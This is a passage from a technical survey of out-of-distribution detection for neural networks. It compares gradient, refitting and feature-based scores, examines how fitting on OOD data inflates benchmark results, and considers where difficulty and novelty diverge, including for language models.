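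To explain the different rankings, the analysis measured neural collapse. In neural collapse, the features of each class tend to gather around a single point as a classifier trains, the class means spread out evenly, and the last layer's weight vectors line up with those means. By one measure, the mismatch between weights and class means was 0.03 to 0.13 for the VGG-13 networks and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers. Scores based on class means and boundaries did better when collapse was strong, while gradient and reconstruction scores did better when it was weak. Differences in collapse correlated with differences in ranking (coefficients of 0.37 to 0.70), but the analysis did not vary collapse directly, so it does not establish a cause.

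The tests compared many pairs of scores without correcting for the number of comparisons. A correction could add scores to the top groups but would not remove any. pNML's place in the top group on transformers is therefore fairly secure, but its absence from the top group on VGG-13 does not show that it performed worse than the scores in that group.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to choose detectors using eight measurements of collapse, without any OOD images. They trained the selection rule on VGG-13 networks and applied it to 18-layer residual networks. Compared with always using CTM, the best detector on the rule's shortlist cut the gap to the best available score by 55% to 80%. But on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same size worked about as well. Someone using a new transformer therefore can't yet rely on the rule to decide whether pNML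 is a good choice.

ImageNet tests show that OpenOOD's old Mahalanobis results understate how well distance scores can work. Mahalanobis++, which first scales each feature vector to length 1, was the best score in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the original version.

### Recognizing a dataset instead of novelty

A detector that someone fits using OOD images may learn to recognize the dataset they came from. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this inflates reported results. They used 11 public ImageNet networks and trained six architectures on CIFAR-100, with three seeds each. For each OOD dataset they compared two procedures:

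1. Fit the detector using half of that dataset's images, and test it on the other half.
2. Fit the detector using the other OOD datasets, and test it on the same images as in the first procedure.

Both procedures use the same in-distribution images. The first tests on new images, so it would reveal a detector that had memorized individual pictures, but not one that had learned how the network responds to house numbers in general.

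As a reference, Lee and Kang used a score that needs no OOD data and has no adjustable constant. If $d_c(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from an input's normalized features to the mean of class $c$, the score is

$$S_{\text{VR}}(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \operatorname{Var}_c\left(d_c(x)\right)$$

A high score indicates an OOD input. A familiar image is usually close to one class and far from the others, so its smallest distance is low and its distances vary widely. The table compares the AUROC of this score with that of several fitted detectors.

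| Fitted part | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, held-out dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, chosen on OpenOOD's validation data | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| One constant, chosen on the OOD data | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Weights for 13 summary quantities | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
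| A weight for every feature | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

With a weight for every feature, the CIFAR-100 detector appeared almost 14 points better than the unfitted score, but it was six points worse on an unseen dataset. On ImageNet, the improvement shrank from almost ten points to about two and a half.

The number of fitted parameters was not the main cause. Lee and Kang gave networks the same 13 quantities and increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000. The gap between the two procedures grew by only 1.6 points, and held-out AUROC fell by 0.3.

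It mattered more whether the detector could identify which class an image was near. One comparison gave two detectors the distances to all classes. The first received them in a fixed order, so it could learn that house numbers tend to lie near a particular class. The second received them sorted by size, which hides the class. With 13 inputs to each detector, the gap on ImageNet was 11.5 points with the fixed order and 2.3 points with the sorted distances. On CIFAR-100, the gaps were 17.8 and 5.7 points.

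A formula for linear detectors explains the difference. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the mean of the ID data to the mean of OOD dataset $t$, scaled by the spread of the data. Fitting on dataset $t$ gives a detector that points along $\Delta_t$, while fitting on the other datasets gives one that points along their average displacement. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between the two, the separation falls from $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$ to $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$, so the loss is

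$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

The average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide the class and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. If $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert = 2$, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92 for Gaussian data, the AUROC on a held-out dataset would be about 0.90 with a cosine of 0.91 and 0.72 with a cosine of 0.42. Across 274 combinations of network and input type, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured gaps.

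These results are relevant to the gradient detector of Lee and AlRegib, who used the first procedure. The Mahalanobis method in their comparison had a similar advantage, because it fits a separate set of layer weights for each OOD dataset. Lee and Kang did not test gradient detectors, and lists of gradient lengths may reveal less about the class than raw features. Still, an AUROC of 0.998 under that procedure does not measure how well the detector would recognize an unfamiliar source.

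FOLD is less exposed to inflated results because it has only one normalization constant, and Lee and Kang found no inflation from choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation data. They tested a different score, so FOLD's results could still be somewhat inflated. GradNorm and the closed-form pNML regret fit nothing to OOD images. Researchers can still favor a method by choosing its design on the test sets, and Igoe and colleagues selected a feature norm of order 0.3 this way. In the table above, choosing one constant on the test dataset inflated results by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Inflation of that size would explain only part of their gain of almost four points.

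### What each method costs

Lu and colleagues sort detectors by whether they require modifying or retraining the model. Effort scores need a finer division, because a user who can't retrain a network may have access to all its weights or only to its outputs. The table covers the main families of detectors for a classifier with $C$ classes.

| Method | Backward passes per input | Refits per input | Stored training statistics | Access needed |
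|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, energy | 0 | 0 | None | Probabilities or logits |
| Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | Class means and a covariance matrix | Penultimate features |
| KNN | 0 | 0 | Features of training images | Penultimate features |
| GradNorm (last layer) | 0 | 0 | None | Penultimate features and probabilities |
| FOLD | 0 | 0 | One constant | Penultimate features and last-layer weights |
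| Closed-form pNML | 0 | 0 | One matrix | Penultimate features and probabilities |
| Whole-network gradient, one target | 1 | 0 | None, or a small second network | All weights |
| Whole-network gradient, every label | $C$ | 0 | None | All weights |
| Projected gradients | 1 | 0 | Directions as long as the weight vector | All weights |
| Laplace or sketched curvature | At least 1 | 0 | Curvature of the training loss | All weights |
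| VoG | 1 per checkpoint | 0 | Mean and spread for each class | Saved checkpoints |
| pNML with a Gaussian penalty | About $5C$ to $10C$ | $C$ | A Gaussian over the weights | All weights |
| pNML with fine-tuning | Repeated passes through the training data | $C$ | The training data | Weights and training data |
| Likelihood regret | 100 to refit the encoder | 1 | None | A trained VAE |

The differences in compute are large. For one CIFAR-10 image, Bibas and colleagues' fine-tuning processes about five million training images. Replacing the training data with a Gaussian penalty avoids this, but taking ten gradient steps for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would still require 10,000 backward passes per image.

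The closed-form regret needs much less memory than KNN. For a network with 2,048 penultimate features, the regret's matrix takes about 17 megabytes at 32-bit precision, while KNN would need about 10.5 gigabytes to store the features of all 1.28 million ImageNet training images.

Counting backward passes understates the delay for detectors that use whole-network gradients. These detectors need a separate gradient for each image, but standard software sums the gradients over a batch. This makes it harder for methods such as Wang and Ji's to process many images at once.

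### When a gradient or refit adds information

For a fully connected layer with input activations $a$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights is $\delta a^\top$, where $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Its L2 length is

$$\lVert \delta a^\top \rVert_2 = \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \, \lVert a \rVert_2$$

The forward pass already gives $a$, and in the last layer it also gives $\delta$, so scores such as GradNorm and GradOrth contain no information beyond the features and probabilities.

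In earlier layers, only the error signal $\delta$ requires a backward pass. A whole-network gradient is worth computing if $\delta$ separates ID from OOD inputs better than the activations at the same layers do. Wang and Ji's method improved slightly when it included earlier layers, and scoring each layer's activations separately would show how much of that improvement came from $\delta$.

Refitting adds information about how tightly the training data constrain the answer. When only the last layer changes, though, the closed-form regret captures most of this information without refitting. Refitting earlier layers could reveal more, but the pNML experiments with fine-tuning or a Gaussian penalty did not measure AUROC, so they do not show that the extra computation improves detection.

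The case for using gradients is stronger in generative models, where the likelihood from the forward pass can be badly misleading. For single images, however, Glow benefited much more than diffusion models did.

Researchers could also combine an effort score with a forward-pass score, but Lee and Kang's results show that such a combination can easily appear to help. Compared with the unfitted score, fitting weights to their 13 quantities raised held-out AUROC by one point on ImageNet and lowered it by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, while the usual test showed gains of three and more than four points. To find out whether a gradient adds anything, researchers should fit the combination with and without it and compare the two on an OOD dataset not used for fitting.

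## Inputs on which difficulty and novelty come apart

Benchmark averages do not show which inputs a detector gets wrong. An effort score measures how hard an input is for a network to fit, but the detector's user wants to know whether the input is new. For a network that classifies cats and dogs, an input can be familiar and easy to fit, familiar and hard, new and easy, or new and hard.

| Input | Example | Effort score | Result |
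|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and easy | A cat in the middle of the picture, against a plain wall | Low | Correctly accepted |
| Familiar and hard | A cat half hidden behind a chair, next to a dog | High | False alarm |
| Novel and hard | A pizza that leaves the network undecided | High | Correctly flagged |
| Novel and easy | A fox that the network classifies as a dog with 99% confidence | Low | Missed |

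A score that responds only to difficulty can still look good on a benchmark. Suppose it gives every hard input one value and every easy input a lower one. Let $r_{\text{OOD}}$ and $r_{\text{ID}}$ be the shares of hard inputs in the two groups. Counting ties as half,

$$\text{AUROC} = r_{\text{OOD}}(1-r_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[r_{\text{OOD}}\,r_{\text{ID}} + (1-r_{\text{OOD}})(1-r_{\text{ID}})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + r_{\text{OOD}} - r_{\text{ID}}\right)$$

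If 90% of the OOD images and 10% of the ID images are hard, the AUROC is 0.90. If 60% of the ID images are hard instead, the AUROC falls to 0.65, even though the network and the score are the same.

### Familiar inputs that are hard

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, so a network trained on ImageNet can have low confidence on them even though those classes were in its training data. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these images. They found that confidence scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's thousand, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

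They did not test effort scores, but the formulas suggest which scores would have the same problem. When a prediction changes from 99% for one class to an even split between two, the uncertainty factor $1-\sum_k p_k^2$ rises from 0.02 to 0.50. ExGrad, the trace of the Fisher information and FOLD all depend on this factor or a similar one, so they would probably flag many of these images. GradNorm's output factor barely changes. Exact refitting should also work well on ambiguous inputs, since the familiar input in the two-feature example had almost no regret despite its 50% prediction.

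Refitting has more trouble with rare inputs. Suppose $n$ training images have the same features as a new input, and no other images constrain that direction in feature space. The new input's leverage is then $1/(n+1)$, which is about 0.001 for a thousand images, 0.5 for one and 1 for none. A dog of a breed that appears once in the training data therefore has leverage much closer to that of an unknown animal than to that of a common breed, even though it comes from the training distribution.

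*Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* shows the 25 ImageNet test images with the highest VoG scores and the 25 with the lowest, using the predicted class as the label. All fifty are ID, so a detector that took a high VoG as a sign of novelty would wrongly flag all 25 high-scoring images. These images tended to have cluttered backgrounds, unusual viewpoints or partly hidden objects. The network misclassified 15 of them, including a bee that it labeled a paintbrush. It classified the other ten correctly, including a dragonfly with the highest score of all. It misclassified only three of the low-scoring images, and one of those errors was answering "tub" instead of "bathtub".

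Setting the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs fixes the false-alarm rate on the calibration data at 5%, but doesn't control which inputs are rejected. If 10% of the images are hard and all the false alarms fall on those, the detector rejects half of the hard images. If the share of hard images later rises to 40%, for instance because the camera is now also used at night, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%.

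Mislabeled examples are hard to fit only when the score uses their wrong labels, so they cause false alarms mainly when someone screens a labeled dataset for out-of-distribution images.

### Unseen classes that look easy

Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently classified many of them as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. Large networks make similar errors. For ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, confidence scores were close to chance at detecting the striped patterns in the Textures dataset as OOD. Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

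The fox in the table shows why measuring effort need not help. With "dog" as the stand-in label, the loss is $-\log 0.99$, or 0.01. The gradient is small too, even when it covers the whole network. If $G$ is the length of the longest logit gradient $\nabla_\theta f_k$, the formula for the loss gradient implies

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert \le 2\,(1-p_y)\,G$$

Suppose the fox has $G = 100$, twice the value for an ordinary dog that the network recognizes with 90% confidence. The limit is 2 for the fox and 10 for the dog. The early layers may respond very differently to the two animals, but confidence in the answer shrinks the whole gradient. GradNorm would also tend to accept the fox, because it treats confident predictions as familiar.

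Now suppose the fox has the same penultimate features as 1,000 training dogs, and refitting changes only the last layer. Refitting with the label "dog" gives "dog" a probability of practically 1. Refitting with the label "cat" gives "cat" a probability of only 1/1001, because the 1,000 dogs have the same features. The two probabilities sum to about 1.001, so the regret is about 0.001, the same as for another dog with these features.

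Refitting the earlier layers might separate the fox from the dogs, but only if the network can relabel the fox more easily than an ordinary dog within the allowed number of steps. The published refitting experiments on classifiers did not test near-OOD classes like the fox.

### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues argue that such failures are not faults of particular scores. Their reasoning runs as follows:

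1. Training rewards a classifier for learning features that separate its own classes. A network that only has to tell cars from trucks has no reason to learn what distinguishes a dog from both.
2. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features lie far from the training features. Confidence scores measure whether the network is unsure which known label to assign.
3. Neither is the probability that the input comes from another distribution. A new class can have familiar features and a confident prediction, while a familiar input can have unusual features or an uncertain one.
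4. Refining these scores therefore leaves some errors in place.

To measure these errors, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on new images from the same sources. No real detector has this advantage. On ImageNet-OOD, the classifier still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. A nonlinear classifier might extract more from the same features, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call the shortfall irreducible.

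The gap between this classifier and ordinary detectors was larger, and much of it came from not knowing which features to use. When Li and colleagues used OOD data to choose how many principal directions the Mahalanobis score should keep, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. Directions that suited one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. So the features of large pretrained models mostly contain the information needed to separate known from unknown classes, but nobody can tell in advance which features to use.

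### Whether it applies to gradients and refitting

The argument applies fully to scores that depend only on the last layer's features and probabilities, including GradNorm, FOLD and the closed-form regret. Its first step applies only partly to whole-network gradients, because they also depend on earlier layers. But these gradients add millions of directions with no indication of which ones matter, so they may make it harder to find the right features.

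Refitting can also weight feature directions wrongly for the task. Leverage divides each squared feature component by how much the training features vary along that direction. Suppose an unseen class differs from the known ones by 3 units in a direction where the training features have a variance of 9, and by chance also differs by 0.3 units in a direction with a variance of 0.01. The large difference contributes $3^2/9 = 1$ to the variance-scaled squared distance, and the small one contributes $0.3^2/0.01 = 9$.

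An experiment with the Mahalanobis score, which uses a similar weighting, suggests that this problem is real. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the score's covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. This made the model describe the ImageNet features less accurately, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step.

One of their objections is less convincing when applied to refitting. They point out that uncertainty about the weights shrinks as training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. They tested this with a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation for its last layer. As the training set grew, the network got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a network with fixed weights. However, they scored inputs by the maximum softmax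 probability, which mixes uncertainty about the weights with uncertainty about the label. Once the uncertainty about the weights vanishes, this score reflects only uncertainty about the label.

Leverage by itself can still rank a new input above more familiar ones as the training set grows. Suppose one training image in a thousand covers the direction that the new input uses. With 10,000 training images, the new input's leverage is about 0.09, compared with about 0.0001 for an input in a direction that all of them cover. With ten million, the values are about 0.0001 and 0.0000001. The new input's leverage is still about a thousand times higher, so a threshold set on ID inputs can separate the two.

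For generative models, Li and colleagues object that a density $p(x)$ is not enough, because the probability that $x$ came from elsewhere depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$. Refitting doesn't supply the numerator, because the refitted model describes the single input and not the distribution it came from. In their one-dimensional example, the ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and the OOD data one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The best possible score is $x$ itself, with an AUROC of 0.92. Refitting the mean to each input raises its log-likelihood by $x^2/2$, and this increase ranks inputs exactly as the original likelihood does. Both have an AUROC of only 0.86, because without knowing that the OOD data lie on the right, one has to flag inputs on both sides.

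Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to Li and colleagues but describes the two analyses as complementary. The work began with an AUROC of 0.326 for detecting memos, a supposedly unfamiliar type of document. Memos were in fact one of the classes in the training data, so the detector had been right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. Some apparent failures therefore come from correctable mistakes in the benchmark.

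The corrected tests nevertheless support the original argument. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with labels for both groups had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to ID data matched it. When the unseen class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware, for example, the detectors had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60, compared with 0.88 for the classifier. As with the large ImageNet models, the two groups differed, but fitting a detector only to ID data did not reveal how.

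### Familiar classes with a changed appearance

Effort scores often react strongly to changes in an image's appearance that don't change its class, as both VoG and Lee and AlRegib's detector did with corrupted images. Flagging these images is useful when the change makes the network fail, as inverting a color channel did in Martin and Elster's test, but a nuisance when the network still recognizes the object.

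The user can't tell from a single score which of these has happened. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of OOD input for CIFAR-10 networks, including flipped photographs, butterflies and handwritten digits. Energy, the Mahalanobis score and a third score based on embeddings separated most of them from ID images, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. A small network trained to identify the kind of input from its score did much worse than the ordinary detectors did at the simpler task of separating OOD from ID images.

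They also prove that for almost any single score, including gradient norms, regret and confidence, other distributions exist that produce exactly the same scores as the training distribution. The proof takes inputs that share a score and makes some of them more common and others rarer. For example, if cats and dogs have the same distribution of gradient norms, cats alone produce the same scores as an even mixture of the two. But the constructed distributions contain only inputs that the training distribution could also produce, so Zhang and colleagues' definition would not count them as OOD. The theorem therefore does not prove that a score must miss a new class.

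Training that makes unfamiliar images hard for a network can also make familiar classes hard. When Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with outlier exposure, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 classes with a changed appearance was more than 10% lower than with ordinary training.

Inputs built to deceive a network can also score close to familiar inputs, so a low effort score does not rule out deliberate manipulation.

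### Vision transformers and language models

Few researchers have tested gradient or refitting scores on transformers. In the main tests on vision transformers, described earlier, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the closed-form pNML regret did well, and Wang and Ji found that GradNorm did badly. Neither team refitted a transformer's earlier layers.

Balachandran's document experiments come close to testing effort. The detector switches off 25 different sets of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the input, and records how far the input's representation moves. This measures how sensitive the representation is to changes in the network, rather than how much the network would have to change to learn the input. On the corrected benchmark, the method had a lower AUROC than a plain Mahalanobis score on three of four unseen document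 types. On scientific documents, for example, its AUROC was 0.818, compared with 0.862 for the Mahalanobis score.

For large language models, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, use parameter gradients to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Their method works as follows:

1. Attach a fixed response to the question, either "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and compute the loss on that response.
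2. Compute the gradient of this loss for one weight matrix in each layer.
3. Using labeled examples, average the gradients for questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between a new question's gradient and these averages, layer by layer.
5. Give the similarities to a small transformer, which predicts the outcome.

The cosine similarity keeps a gradient's direction and discards its length. Kamat and colleagues chose it because the length varies with the length of the text and with the vocabulary. A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be for a score based on the gradient of a prompt's own words. If the gradients of $T$ words were independent, with mean $\bar g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$, their average would have an expected squared length of

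$$\lVert \bar g \rVert^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_g}{T}$$

The second term is a hundred times larger for a 10-word prompt than for a 1,000-word prompt, so a detector could flag a prompt as novel just because it is short. Neighboring words are not independent, which would change the size of the effect.

Across eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, the method separated correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86. On TriviaQA, one of these sets, its AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for the model's confidence. Part of this advantage may come from training on labeled answers, which the confidence score does not use. Kamat and colleagues also compared their method with a classifier trained on last-layer activations, but that classifier had a lower AUROC than plain confidence on all eleven models. Their method, which uses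 gradients from many layers, easily beat this classifier, but it might not beat one that used activations from the same layers.

According to the paper's summary, over 97% of the useful signal is in the last five layers. But using only the first five layers still gave 96% to 97% of the full method's accuracy, so the signal seems to be available almost everywhere in the network.

These results concern difficulty, not novelty. By their standard, a method should flag the questions a model gets wrong, even familiar ones, and pass unusual questions that it gets right. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) likewise adapts OOD techniques to find wrong answers, in this case on reasoning tasks, by treating the choice of each next word as a classification. Finding wrong answers may be the more useful goal for someone who only wants to know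 whether to trust an answer, but focusing on it has left almost no direct evidence on whether parameter gradients or refitting can detect unfamiliar inputs to a language model.

### When the training data are broad or undisclosed

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) points out that researchers typically train a small model on one dataset and test it on another, which makes the two groups clearly different. A language model's training data may cover most subjects a user is likely to raise, and its developer may not publish that data, so "in-distribution" can mean several things.

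| Meaning | What a user needs in order to check it | Effort scores that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles the pretraining data | The pretraining data | Refitting or curvature, if the data are available |
| Resembles the fine-tuning data | The fine-tuning data | Refitting, curvature or projected gradients based on those data |
| Belongs to the intended task | A definition of the task, or examples | None directly |
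| Is something the model handles correctly | Labeled answers | Gradient patterns like those in *Grad Detect* |

Whether an input counts as novel can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a customer-service model is fine-tuned on questions about bank accounts, but its pretraining data included thousands of recipes. A question about baking bread would be familiar from pretraining and easy to answer correctly, even though it falls outside the fine-tuning data and the intended task. A low effort score would correctly reflect how easy the question is, but a bank that relied on the score to reject such questions would accept this one.

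Even with full access to the data, someone has to decide which differences count as novel. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. Under a model of how often each breed occurs, any dog would look about a hundred times more unusual than any cat, but a user looking for other animals would consider both familiar.

Fine-tuning can make the boundary between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs clearer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes experiments in which fine-tuning LLaMA language models on ID data improved OOD detection. This suits users who have a specific task and examples of it, but it does not reveal what data the model was pretrained on.

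Broad pretraining may also make confidence better, and effort worse, at detecting classes outside a classifier's label set. Some of the image classifiers that Li and colleagues tested had been pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, which includes the classes in ImageNet-OOD. For these models, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose sharply, while accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet classes hardly changed. Under the feature-extraction hypothesis, the same pretraining should make effort worse at detecting the ImageNet-OOD classes, because the network already has suitable features for them and needs to change less to fit them. Li and colleagues did not measure gradients or refit these models, so this prediction is untested.
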